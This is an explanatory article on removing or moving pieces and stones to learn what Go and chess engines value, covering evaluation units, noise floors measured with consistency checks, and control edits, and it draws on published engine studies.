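# Editing board positions to find what Go and chess engines value

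## How the engines evaluate a position, and what an edit can reveal

A Go or chess engine is a program that takes a position, estimates which side is better and picks a move. The best engines play far above human level in both games, and players from beginners to champions study with them. An engine outputs a move, usually with a predicted continuation, and an evaluation, which is a single number for how good the position is. A player can't see from these which piece or stone made the difference. One way to find out is to make a small change to the board, such as removing a knight or giving the other side the move, then run the engine again and compare the two evaluations.

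What that comparison is worth depends on where the numbers come from.

### Inside an engine

Engines still follow the scheme Claude Shannon proposed for computer chess in 1950 (Press and Golubev, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026). They search possible continuations, evaluate the resulting positions, and choose the move that leads to the best result if both sides play well. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. A knight counted for about three pawns, an exposed king lowered the score by a set amount, and anyone could read these values in the source code. Neural networks have since replaced those tables, and their code has no line that gives a knight's value.

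Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop, stays closest to Shannon's scheme. Version 18 heads the CCRL 40/15 list, which ranks engines by their games against each other, and it evaluates millions of positions per second. Its neural part is a value network, which takes a position and returns an evaluation without searching. The network is small and fast, so the program can call it at the ends of a huge number of lines, and the search skips branches that cannot change the result. The evaluation on the screen is therefore for a position some way ahead, at the end of the best line the search has found.

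Stockfish gives that figure in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White. Francesco Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, turns centipawns into a win probability with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · s))

where s is the score in centipawns. A score of zero becomes 50 per cent, and a lead of one pawn becomes about 59 per cent.

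Leela Chess Zero, for years Stockfish's main rival, and KataGo, the leading publicly available Go engine, are modeled on AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. They use larger networks than Stockfish and examine far fewer positions. Besides the value network, they have a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining.

A tree search joins the two. From the position on the board, the program steps down through moves it has already examined, and at each step it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

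Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it. The count n(a) is how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all the moves available at that point, and c is a constant. A likely move scores well when it has few tries, but its average evaluation matters more as the tries increase. A visit ends when the path reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average of every move along the path. After hundreds or thousands of visits, the engine usually plays the move it has visited most. With a single visit there is no tree, so the engine's choice comes from the network alone.

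These networks learn what a good position looks like without human instruction. The network starts with random settings and plays games against itself with the help of the search. Training then uses every position in a finished game to move the value network's output towards the actual result and the policy network's output towards the share of visits the search gave each move. The corrected network plays the next batch, and this cycle repeats over millions of games. Stockfish's developers instead train their network largely on data from Leela.

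Because KataGo learns from self-play, a 60 per cent rating for Black can be read as an estimate of how often Black would win if copies of KataGo played on from that position. Black's chances could be different in a game between two people, or between a person and the engine.

KataGo, which David Wu created, also predicts the final score. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse attributes much of the program's popularity to this estimate, since people also judge Go positions by counting points. Morse also describes a community of volunteers who look for positions KataGo misjudges, mostly complicated fights over whether a group survives, so that the program can train on them. An evaluation from one version of KataGo may therefore not hold in the next.

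### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, which is 19 lines by 19 in the full game. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and then removes the whole group from the board.

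An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. Under most rules a player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group with two eyes is therefore safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and filling either one alone is illegal. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is dead, even while its stones remain on the board, and players seldom capture it.

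A game of Go ends when both players pass. Each side counts its territory, the empty points it has surrounded, plus either its captures or its living stones, depending on the rule set. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi. Fair komi is now thought to be about 7.5 points on the full board, and the half point prevents a draw. The evaluation of a Go position depends largely on which groups will live, and one stone can decide whether thirty others survive, so a small edit can change the evaluation greatly.

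### Three meanings of "value"

An engine's "values" could mean its objective, its evaluation of a position, or the weight it gives to a feature of that position. The objective is what the engine's makers trained or built it to achieve. Leela's objective is to win the game; KataGo's makers added a smaller reward for the margin in points. An evaluation is the engine's estimate of how good a particular position is. A feature, such as an extra rook or a stone that cuts two groups apart, carries some weight within that evaluation. These three can easily differ. When an engine gives up its queen to force checkmate, its objective stays the same and its evaluation rises, even though the queen carries more weight than any other piece in most other positions.

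Editing a position yields a difference:

Δ = V(x′) − V(x)

Here x is the original position, x′ is the edited one, and V is the evaluation, always from the same player's point of view. Many engines report evaluations from the viewpoint of whoever is to move, so a tester who changes the side to move has to flip the sign of one evaluation. When the edit removes a piece, a negative Δ means the piece was helping that player.

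In one of Spinnato's positions, White has a king and two rooks against Black's king and queen, with White to move, and the engine evaluates White's chances at 50 per cent. Removing the rook on e3 lowers them to 27.7 per cent, so Δ is −22.3 percentage points. Removing the black queen instead raises them to 99.7 per cent, a Δ of +49.7. Removing the other rook, on e4, lowers White's chances by a similar 21.7 points, but that rook also blocks the diagonal between Black's queen and White's king. Taking it away puts White in check, so the 21.7 points reflect both the lost rook and the exposed king.

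Δ directly measures how much the evaluation depends on that rook, on that square, with everything else in place. It does not measure the value of a rook in general. It also cannot establish the engine's objective, since programs with different objectives could produce the same difference.

### Why this rather than that

Chess players made such edits in their heads long before they had engines. Spinnato traces the habit to José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, who recommended simplifying a position to bring out features that may decide the endgame, such as a majority of pawns on one wing. Mark Dvoretsky and Jesús de la Villa encourage players to remove pieces mentally and see what is left of the position. This can show that a knight is idle, because an attack works just as well without it, or that it is in the way, because the attack works better. But the same player must then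 judge the imagined position, and is prone to the same misjudgements that made the exercise necessary. With an engine, the player still chooses the edit, but the engine evaluates the resulting position.

Both versions of the exercise rest on a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?" Suppose KataGo gives Black an 80 per cent chance of winning, but only 45 per cent when one black stone in the centre is removed. An explanation of the 80 per cent alone could correctly cite every stone on the board, the komi and whose turn it is. Explaining why it is 80 rather than 45 takes much less, because the features the two boards share cannot by themselves account for the gap. The explanation has to involve the missing stone and what it was doing for the stones around it. Smaller edits leave fewer possible causes. If a tester had removed six stones, the 35-point difference would be hard to attribute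 to any one of them.

An edit shows a piece's value only relative to the alternative the tester picked. Comparing a knight with an empty square shows what the knight adds. Comparing it with a bishop on the same square shows how much more it adds than a bishop would, which may be zero or negative. Neither comparison is inherently the correct one, so a report of "the value of the knight" is incomplete unless it names the alternative.

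Moves can be compared in the same way. Press and Golubev explain an engine's choice by asking what becomes true after one move but not after another. They do this because a move's merit often lies in the continuations it allows or prevents, which are not visible on the current board. For example, a side with more material can still be lost if the opponent has a reply that forces mate.

### How far "superhuman" holds

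All this effort makes sense only if the engine's judgement is better than ours. In chess nobody disputes that it is. In Go this became less clear in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. Shin lost the first game heavily and then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to 천's (2026) report in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*.

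Shin played with a two-stone handicap, which means Black places two stones before White's first move and White gets only half a point of komi. Morse puts that head start at about 18 points. An earlier report by the same journalist, 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game and notes the handicap. Shin also had more time. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper account, reports that Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

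Even so, the result surprised people who follow the game. By Morse's account, FineArt, a strong Chinese engine, wins roughly nine in ten of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap, though at a minute a move. Lee Se-dol, who lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in 2016, has said that he lost to AI programs even with two stones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. Morse also points out that Shin gave back only about seven points of the head start in the last game, close to the value of fair komi. Morse does not believe this means the contest would be nearly even without a handicap, and with good reason, since a player protecting a large lead and an engine trying to overturn one do not play as they would from a level start.

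KataGo is superhuman in the sense that it is stronger than any living player in an ordinary even game. But the best human would not necessarily lose if given plenty of time to think and an 18-point head start, and opponents who target particular blind spots have beaten KataGo without any head start.

Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in these three games, contrary to the usual picture of computers, but that KataGo was better at judging positions. In Morse's view, Shin could not choose between two long lines that ended in quite different positions, one leaving him ahead by perhaps seven points and the other by eight or nine. This is one teacher's impression of three games, but it fits a program that had 20 seconds a move and a very well-trained value network. If Morse is right, the engine's ability that people most lack is its judgment of positions, which it reports only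 as a number.

The second game also showed that the number does not account for who the opponent is. Shin steered the game into an enormous memorised corner sequence, which used up board space and so protected the lead. According to Morse, KataGo played along because the sequence would be very hard for an opponent seeing it for the first time. Nothing in KataGo's input indicates that its opponent is a person, let alone one who has spent years studying KataGo's answers.

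### Filan's challenge

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, set the challenge of knowing everything that the best Go bot knows about Go. The bot had to be as good as the current best. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the bot, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way without copying the network's weights.

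People concerned with AI oversight took an interest because they face the same problem with higher stakes. When a system has better judgement than its supervisor, the supervisor cannot check a decision by thinking it through again, and has to find out what the system has learned. Go engines are convenient for practising this because they have knowledge that people want and lack, and a mistake would at worst lose someone a game. Filan also thought the exercise would push researchers beyond identifying visual patterns in a network and towards understanding how it plans.

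Several readers thought the goal was hopeless as worded. A bot's knowledge might amount to a weighted sum of twenty thousand board features that is accurate but can't be shortened. Chess already has endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces, and it is unclear what understanding such a table would involve beyond knowing how a computer built it. Others suggested a looser goal, in which a person could get a correct answer to any particular question without holding all the knowledge at once. Filan saw working out what "know" should mean here as part of the task.

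Edited positions suit the less strict goal. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can remove a stone from the board and get a new evaluation within seconds, without examining the network's internals. But the result applies only to the stone and position that person chose to test, and the same stone may have no value once a group on the far side of the board has died.

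## Choosing what to read from the engine and measuring its noise

A single query to KataGo returns several evaluations of the same position. KataGo's documentation lists a win rate and score lead from the search, and a "raw" win rate and lead directly from the neural network. A tester who removes one stone therefore gets more than one Δ, and these can differ a good deal. Even after choosing one, the tester doesn't yet know whether a change of, say, four percentage points comes from the missing stone or from noise in the engine's evaluations.

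### The network alone or the engine with search

The network's evaluation shows what it has learned, but search can hide this. If the value network wrongly evaluates a surrounded group as alive, a few hundred visits may be enough for the search to find the capture and correct the final evaluation, while the network's own evaluation is still wrong. To find out what the network has learned about surrounded groups, a tester should read its evaluation alone, at one visit. To find out why KataGo played a certain move in a game, the tester should search with the same number of visits as in that game, because the engine used that search to choose the move.

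Stockfish is best read with its search on, because the program never picks a move from a single call to its network.

Searching longer can make an engine less accurate. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, checked KataGo against a program that solves certain Go endgames exactly. One of their harder sets had 22 problems in which White moves first and can win by half a point. KataGo's policy network alone chose a winning move 58.2 per cent of the time, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 73.6 per cent. As they repeatedly doubled the limit, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose for a while and then declined. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its win rates for the winning and losing moves were too similar to tell them apart. An edit worth half a point could therefore reverse the true result of such a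 position but hardly change KataGo's evaluation.

It is often worth recording both the network's evaluation and the searched one, because a disagreement between them can help explain why a stone matters. AutoGo, a Go program with a teaching mode, displays both values for each top move so that players can see where search changed the network's evaluation. In an edited position, a stone may barely affect the network's evaluation but change the searched one by thirty points. That stone probably matters because of a sequence of moves that the search found but the network's evaluation did not reflect.

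### Centipawns and win probability

The unit also affects how large an edit's effect looks. Under the Lichess formula introduced earlier, an edit that adds 100 centipawns to an even position raises the win probability *p* from 0.500 to 0.591, a gain of about 0.09. If White is already 600 centipawns ahead, *p* starts at 1/(1 + exp(−2.208)), or 0.901, and the same 100 centipawns raise it only to 0.929, a gain of about 0.03. The first gain in win probability is about three times the second, even though the edits are equal in centipawns, only because the starting evaluations differ.

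The slope of the curve is 0.00368 · p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 per cent and shrinks towards both ends. Under this formula, centipawns are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so every extra 100 centipawns multiplies White's odds by about 1.44, whether those odds were 1 to 1 or 9 to 1.

Win probability is the better unit for measuring whether a piece affects the result, but in a lopsided position it makes almost every piece look unimportant. Lichess converts centipawns to win probability because losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an even game but barely matters in one that is already won. A tester who wants to compare how much a knight matters in ten positions should choose positions with similar evaluations or report both units.

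Win probabilities also work better than centipawns for forced wins. Once Stockfish finds a forced route to a position that its endgame tables list as won, it reports a score close to 200 pawns. An edit that turned a three-pawn advantage into such a win would have a Δ of nearly 20,000 centipawns, which would dominate any average over edits. The same edit would raise the win probability by about 0.25. Shapley values, which divide an evaluation among the pieces, are computed from win probabilities for the same reason.

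Lichess, however, fitted its curve to games between human players rated about 2300, who are strong but far weaker than an engine. Stockfish's developers define their unit using games the program plays against itself. An evaluation of +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. If nearly all the other games from +1.00 are draws, and a draw counts as half a win, Stockfish's expected score there is about 75 per cent, compared with 59 per cent on the Lichess curve. Stockfish can also output its own probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which are the natural choice when the question is about the engine.

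The scale of a centipawn changes between engine versions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records an update to Stockfish's development version. A position that used to show 78 centipawns now shows about 100. The update changed only the display, so the program plays as before. But the Lichess formula converts the old score to a 57 per cent chance of winning and the new one to 59 per cent, so the scores for the original and edited positions have to come from the same version.

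*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) analyzes 26.4 million human games and finds that, in some positions Stockfish rates as equal, one side does reproducibly better even after adjusting for the players' ratings. The side that does worse also spends more time thinking. So an edit can leave Stockfish's evaluation at zero and still make the position harder for a person to play.

### Pricing an edit in points

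Win probability has the same weakness in Go. In a game with a large handicap, Black may gradually lose points over a hundred moves while the win rate stays above 90 per cent, and then one more small mistake makes it drop sharply. The stage of the game matters too, because one point is a slight advantage in the opening but can decide the result near the end.

KataGo's score lead avoids much of this. It is the number of points a player would have to give up to make the game even. This definition came out of an argument among users in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a forum thread by spook, Spight and lightvector. Players objected that the figure KataGo then displayed was not what they meant by points. David Wu, KataGo's creator, who posts as lightvector, agreed that there was a problem. The old figure predicted the average final score if KataGo played on against itself. Wu imagined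 a position where one player is four points behind and has a safe move that keeps it that way. KataGo would avoid that move, because it loses for certain, and choose a wild one that occasionally wins but usually loses by much more. The average result might then be a loss by 20 points, although four extra points would have made the game even.

The old figure would be badly misleading for edited positions. If the edit is a mistake that loses exactly four points in an even game, the old figure moves from 0 to −20, and the lead from 0 to −4. KataGo's notes for version 1.3, which introduced the lead, give an example from the opening, where one free stone used to show up as about 20 points although its fair value is about 14, twice the fair komi. Black already gives White about seven points for moving first, and would have to give about 14 more to make up for the free stone.

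Wu expected the lead to change by one point whenever komi changes by one point. This gives the tester a second way to price an edit, using the win rate alone. Raise or lower komi until Black's win rate is 50 per cent, do the same for the edited board, and subtract:

price = k(x) − k(x′)

Here k is the komi that makes a position even, *x* is the original position and *x′* is the edited one. Suppose Black has an 80 per cent chance of winning at a komi of 7.5, and the game becomes even at 12.5. If the game is even at 6.5 after the tester removes a black stone from the centre, the stone was worth six points to Black. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo, describes a related use of komi in *Updates and a New Run*. To train KataGo on one famous Go problem, the developers set komi in each starting position to whatever KataGo then rated as fair, because they wanted the best score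 and not merely a win.

KataGo accepts only whole and half points of komi, so the tester usually has to interpolate between two settings. Under rules that count living stones as well as territory, the final margin before komi on a full board is nearly always odd. Moving komi from 5.5 to 6.5 therefore rarely changes who wins, so the tester should compare settings two points apart.

The komi method is slower than reading the lead from the screen, but it can expose errors in the displayed lead. KataGo's *Releases* describes a bug in early networks that made the lead stick at around 70 points when the true figure was over 100. An edit that kills a huge group could easily produce a lead that large. Wu also warned that search can distort the lead, because if the planned line of play includes a gamble, the reported lead includes the points that gamble is likely to lose. When the two methods' results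 differ by several points, the network's raw lead may show whether a planned gamble is responsible.

### Positions that must have the same value

Whatever the unit, a difference of three points, or 0.03, may be no larger than the engine's ordinary error. Nobody can measure that error directly, because the true value of most positions is unknown. But some pairs of positions must have the same value, so if an engine evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong.

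Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero with four rules. The first, board transformations, is that rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling rights should not change a position's value, since only pawns and castling depend on the board's orientation. The second, position mirroring, is that the player to move should have the same chances after White and Black exchange setups. The third, forced moves, is that playing the only legal move cannot change the position's value. The fourth, recommended moves, is that playing the engine's preferred move should leave its evaluation about the same, apart from a small drift as the game nears its end.

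The tests used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games for each of three rules. Board transformations need positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so those tests used 200,000 randomly generated positions with four matching pieces on each side. Leela searched 400 positions before each evaluation, enough for superhuman play. Its evaluations run from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win, so a difference of 0.05 equals 2.5 percentage points of expected score. The table gives the share of tests in which the two evaluations differed by more than each listed amount.

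| Rule | Tests | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

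Most differences are small, but on about 180 of the 200,000 boards (0.09 per cent), rotating or reflecting the position shifted the expected score by more than 25 percentage points. These failures can affect play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0 per cent because the move was a blunder that allowed a mating attack.

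Some of the four rows are better guides to Leela's noise than others. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues tried seven transformations of each board and kept the largest difference, which raises the figures in that row. The figures for position mirroring are probably low partly because Leela's network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so exchanging the colours leaves its input almost unchanged. Stockfish 15.1, at a search setting that matched Leela's strength, showed the opposite order, with differences above 0.05 in 25.0 per cent of cases for mirroring and only 7.5 per cent for board transformations. The sizes of the two engines' failures can't be compared directly, because Stockfish reports a win as certain well before it has found a forced mate, which makes its differences larger.

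More search makes the evaluations more consistent, but slowly. On recommended moves, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 53.9 per cent of cases with the network alone, 19.5 per cent at 400 visits and 6.5 per cent at 3,200 visits. The eightfold increase in visits removed two thirds of these failures, and at that rate, halving them takes nearly four times as many visits. Larger failures fell faster, by up to a factor of 6.6.

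Testing random positions also understates how bad the worst cases are. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic search to find worse ones. It started with 1,000 random boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It kept the boards with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, altered them slightly and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela at 1,600 visits, the evaluation changed by more than 0.75 on 0.09 per cent of the boards from the first run, compared with 0.01 per cent of random boards. Two further runs gave broadly similar results, and one of them found a change greater than 1. Small failures were less common in the search, however, with changes of more than 0.05 on about 9 per cent of boards from the search and 15 per cent of random ones.

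Stockfish has since removed its handwritten evaluation, in version 16.1, so the half of the Stockfish results that used it describes a program nobody develops any more. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that KataGo has moved to networks built on transformers, the design behind large language models. A later test of the same kind, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), examines language models on turned and mirrored chess positions. It keeps a pair as equivalent only if Stockfish's two evaluations lie within 80 centipawns and 0.05 in win probability of each other. The test needed some tolerance because 349 of the 500 mirrored pairs lost castling rights in the reflection and so were not exactly equivalent. But a limit of that size would also let through many of the inconsistencies that an edit's effect has to exceed.

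### Setting a noise floor

Failure rates from 2023 are therefore no substitute for measuring the engine in use. The same checks can supply a noise floor, the difference an edit has to exceed before anyone interprets it:

1. Fix the engine version, the network, the number of visits, the rules and the unit. Run the search on a single thread if possible, because parallel threads can make its results vary.
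2. Collect several hundred unedited positions that resemble the one under study, at a similar stage of the game and with a similar evaluation.
3. Give each position a partner with the same true value. In Go any rotation or reflection will do, with the move history left out. In chess, exchange the colours, or rotate the board if there are no pawns or castling rights.
4. Evaluate both positions from the same player's point of view and record the size of the difference.
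5. Take the value that 95 per cent of these differences fall below as the noise floor.

Leela's results show how much step three matters. On board transformations, 6.1 per cent of differences were above 0.1, so the noise floor is a little over 0.1, or five percentage points of expected score. On forced moves, the floor is just above 0.05. An edit with a Δ of 0.08 would therefore be above the forced-move floor but below the board-transformation floor. The higher floor is the safer choice unless there is a reason to prefer one rule for the position at hand.

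The noise floor for the network alone has to be measured separately and is usually much higher. At one visit, 11.2 per cent of Leela's differences on recommended moves exceeded 0.25 and 3.2 per cent exceeded 0.5, which puts the floor between those two values. Some of this is not evaluation noise, because a network without search sometimes recommends a bad move that really does make the position worse. Even so, a network-only Δ of 0.1 on this scale is weak evidence that a piece matters.

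By default, KataGo's network evaluates a position in one of eight board orientations, chosen at random. A setting makes it average over all eight instead. This average is steadier, but without search it is the same however the tester rotates the board. Comparing rotated copies of a position would then give a noise floor of almost zero, even if the network's errors were large, so a tester who uses this setting should first measure the spread between single orientations. KataGo also estimates how uncertain the win rate and score are before the search. This estimate can help to pick out unstable positions, but it is a prediction by the same network.

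The recommended-move check also works in Go, without rotating the board. In *Some Qestions about KataGo and Lizzie*, a forum user reports that White's win rate rose from 29.3 to 31.2 per cent when White played KataGo's preferred move, after a search of 5,000 playouts. If an edit to that position had changed the win rate by two percentage points, there would have been little reason to attribute the change to the edit.

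Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of random variation. Husna and Müller ran each of their experiments five times and averaged the results because KataGo's choices differed from run to run. A tester can do the same for both positions in an edited pair.

The 95 per cent threshold is meant for a single edit chosen in advance. A tester who removes each of 30 pieces in turn should expect one or two results to exceed it by chance, even if none of the pieces matters. Picking the largest result, like the genetic search, selects for the engine's mistakes along with its real judgements. The tester should therefore compare the largest effect among the 30 edits with the largest difference in batches of 30 equivalent pairs.

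An edit can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because an engine may make the same mistake on both boards. In another of Husna and Müller's endgames, KataGo put White's chances below 40 per cent after every move it considered, including the winning move. If it made the same error in every orientation, the measured noise would be zero.

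## Making an edit that changes only one thing

Even an effect well above the noise floor may not come from the change the tester meant to test. Removing a knight, for example, also opens the lines it blocked and leaves the pieces it protected undefended. No edit is entirely free of side effects, but a tester can choose one with few and measure them using a second edit that has the same side effects.

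### What each edit changes

| Edit | What else it changes |
|---|---|
| Removing a chess piece | Opens lines, leaves other pieces undefended and may expose a king. Removing a rook from its corner also ends castling on that side. |
| Removing a stone | Puts its owner a turn behind, gives adjacent enemy groups a liberty and may split a group. |
| Adding a chess piece | Blocks lines and may create threats. A ninth pawn makes the position illegal. |
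| Adding a stone | Gives its owner an extra turn, takes a liberty from adjacent enemy groups and may fill an eye. |
| Recolouring | One side loses a piece or stone and the other gains it, so the effect is often about double. A pawn now moves the other way, and a stone may leave a group with no liberties. |
| Shifting | Keeps the material equal but changes two squares. It may amount to a free move. |
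| Changing the side to move | Gives one player a free turn, so a threat can become a capture. In chess it is illegal if the player now waiting is in check. |
| Withdrawing a castling right | Nothing on the board. It has no effect if the king could never have castled anyway. |
| Changing komi | Nothing on the board, but a player who is now behind has more reason to take risks. |

Removing a black stone from a Go position is equivalent to Black having passed once. Early in the game, that alone loses Black about 14 points, whatever the stone's role. Moving the stone to a nearby point instead keeps the number of turns equal, so it is a better test of whether the exact point matters.

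Castling rights and komi are the cleanest edits because the pieces and stones stay where they are. Komi is also the only edit whose true effect is known exactly. With best play, adding two points of komi reduces Black's margin by two points, which makes komi a good test of the method. If KataGo's estimated lead changes by five points when komi changes by two, the estimate is off by three, so a three-point effect from another edit to the same position is weak evidence.

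The tester has to check that an edited position is legal, because the engine may not. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) found that Stockfish either crashes on an impossible position, such as one with both kings in check, or evaluates it anyway. The paper also tested replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, which should almost never hurt its owner. Stockfish's evaluation for that side very rarely fell after such a swap. This test can reveal a change in the wrong direction, but not whether the size of the change is right.

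Edits can also change the evaluation for reasons unrelated to chess. When Martin and colleagues mirrored or reflected a position, Stockfish listed the legal moves in a different order, so its search took a different path. This explained most of the inconsistencies they found. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the evaluations of the original and its mirror image roughly agreed at every search depth from 12 to 19 half-moves. At depth 20, one was 0.66 pawns and the other was 2.17, and at depth 21 they agreed again. Removing a piece also changes the list of legal moves, so a tester using Stockfish should compare the original and edited boards at several depths.

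Side effects are worst in the middle of a tactical exchange, where moving any piece may win or lose another. Press and Golubev use only quiet positions, in which neither king is in check and no immediate tactic wins material. They also exclude forced mates and positions where one side is far ahead. The same rules work well for pairs of original and edited boards, and both boards should meet them.

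### Letting a program choose the edits

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, automated the choice of edits. To study whether Leela's network considers future moves, they needed pairs of positions in which the best move in one fails in the other for a reason that is hard to see. Their program added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved one other piece to an empty square, which typically gave a few hundred legal candidates per position.

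The program kept edits that lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to less than 10 per cent. It then rejected any that made the position much better for the player to move, because the old move was often still fine and Leela had only switched to a better one, such as capturing a queen that the edit had left undefended. The program also ran a much weaker network on each board and rejected edits that made this network stop favouring the move too. These edits tended to be obvious, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the piece is moving to.

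*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) describes a similar procedure that also requires the original best move to remain legal. An illegal move has a probability of zero however good the idea behind it was, so the drop in its probability would not show anything about what the network had learned.

These filters are useful for studying how a network handles a difference that is known to affect its output. They would badly bias an estimate of how much pawns matter in general, because the program keeps only edits that changed Leela's choice. To estimate that fairly, the tester has to choose the edit before seeing how it affects the engine's output.

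### Subtracting a control edit

A control edit is a change of the same size as the edit being tested, but one that should not matter. Without one, even a large effect can be hard to interpret. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tested a language model on versions of 25 chess puzzles in which one king or pawn had shifted, and the model chose a different move in 96 per cent of them. It may have changed its move because the old solution no longer worked, or it may do so after almost any alteration. The edits were not designed to preserve the solution, so the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

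A test with a control has five steps:

1. Write down the feature of interest, the edit that removes it and the control edit, before running the engine.
2. Collect several dozen quiet positions that have the feature and similar evaluations.
3. Make two new boards from each position, one with the real edit and one with the control. The control should involve the same type of piece, the same colour and the same kind of change.
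4. Check with a referee engine that the control leaves the position's value alone. The referee can be a stronger engine, or the same one with far more search.
5. Evaluate all three boards with the same settings, and subtract the control effect from the effect of the real edit.

If x is the original position, x′ the board with the real edit and c the board with the control, the result for one position is

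D = [V(x′) − V(x)] − [V(c) − V(x)] = V(x′) − V(c)

The original board's evaluation cancels out, so the subtraction compares the two edited boards. Both lack a stone, and neither comes from a real game. If either fact generally shifts the engine's evaluations, it shifts both boards' evaluations by about the same amount and cancels out of D. The tester still needs V(x) to check whether the control effect is small. Averaging D over n positions gives the overall effect, with a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of D.

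In this example with invented numbers, a tester wants to know how much KataGo's network values a black stone that separates two weak white groups, and finds 40 positions with such a stone. The real edit removes that stone. The control edit removes a black stone from deep inside safe black territory. The rules count living stones as well as territory, so removing the control stone does not change Black's score.

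| Board | Black's average lead | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 points | |
| Without the cutting stone | −5.5 points | −9.5 |
| Without the idle stone | 3.2 points | −0.8 |

The average D is −9.5 − (−0.8), or −8.7 points. If the standard deviation of D is 6.0, the standard error is 6.0/√40, about 0.95, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −10.6 to −6.8. The cutting stone clearly affects the network's output. The tester should also look at the spread of the control effects, because changes of five points in both directions could still average −0.8.

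The positions where D is near zero may be the most informative. In some of them, one of the white groups may already have two eyes, so cutting it off threatens nothing.

The control can't cancel side effects specific to the cutting stone. Removing that stone gives the neighbouring white groups extra liberties and weakens Black in the area. The tester could separate these effects from the cut by moving the stone to a neighbouring point where it no longer divides the two groups. If Black's lead then falls to −2.5, a drop of 6.5 points, most of the original 9.5 comes from the stone's exact location. This split is only approximate because the stone may be useful on its new point.

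### Stones that should make no difference

The stone in the invented example was obviously idle, but in a real position someone has to establish this. The clearest available definition of an idle stone is in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which tests engines by adding such stones to positions. If the added stone changes an engine's evaluation or move, the engine has made a mistake.

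They set three conditions. The edited position must be close to the original, which in their tests means adding one stone, or one stone of each colour. It must be equivalent, with the same player to move and about the same chances of winning. And the engine must be right about the original position but wrong about the edited one. A much weaker player, such as a human amateur, must also be able to check both the equivalence and the mistake, because otherwise the test would only show that two engines disagree.

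The referee was KataGo's largest network at the time, searching 800 visits per position. Writing V for its estimate of the win probability, two positions are equivalent if

|V(x) − V(x′)| ≤ 0.1

A stone is meaningless if playing it is worth about as much as passing. The referee evaluates the board with and without the stone, with the same player to move, and the two results must differ by no more than the same 0.1. When an edit adds two stones, each must be meaningless on its own, so a useful black stone can't make up for a useful white one. Lan and colleagues also placed stones only at points that the network confidently predicted would end up as one side's territory, where people can judge them quickly.

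The limit of 0.1 is fairly loose, especially when one side is well ahead. One of the supposedly meaningless stones gains White a little, though not enough to affect the result. A tester who measures effects in points should therefore also require that the control leave the score lead unchanged.

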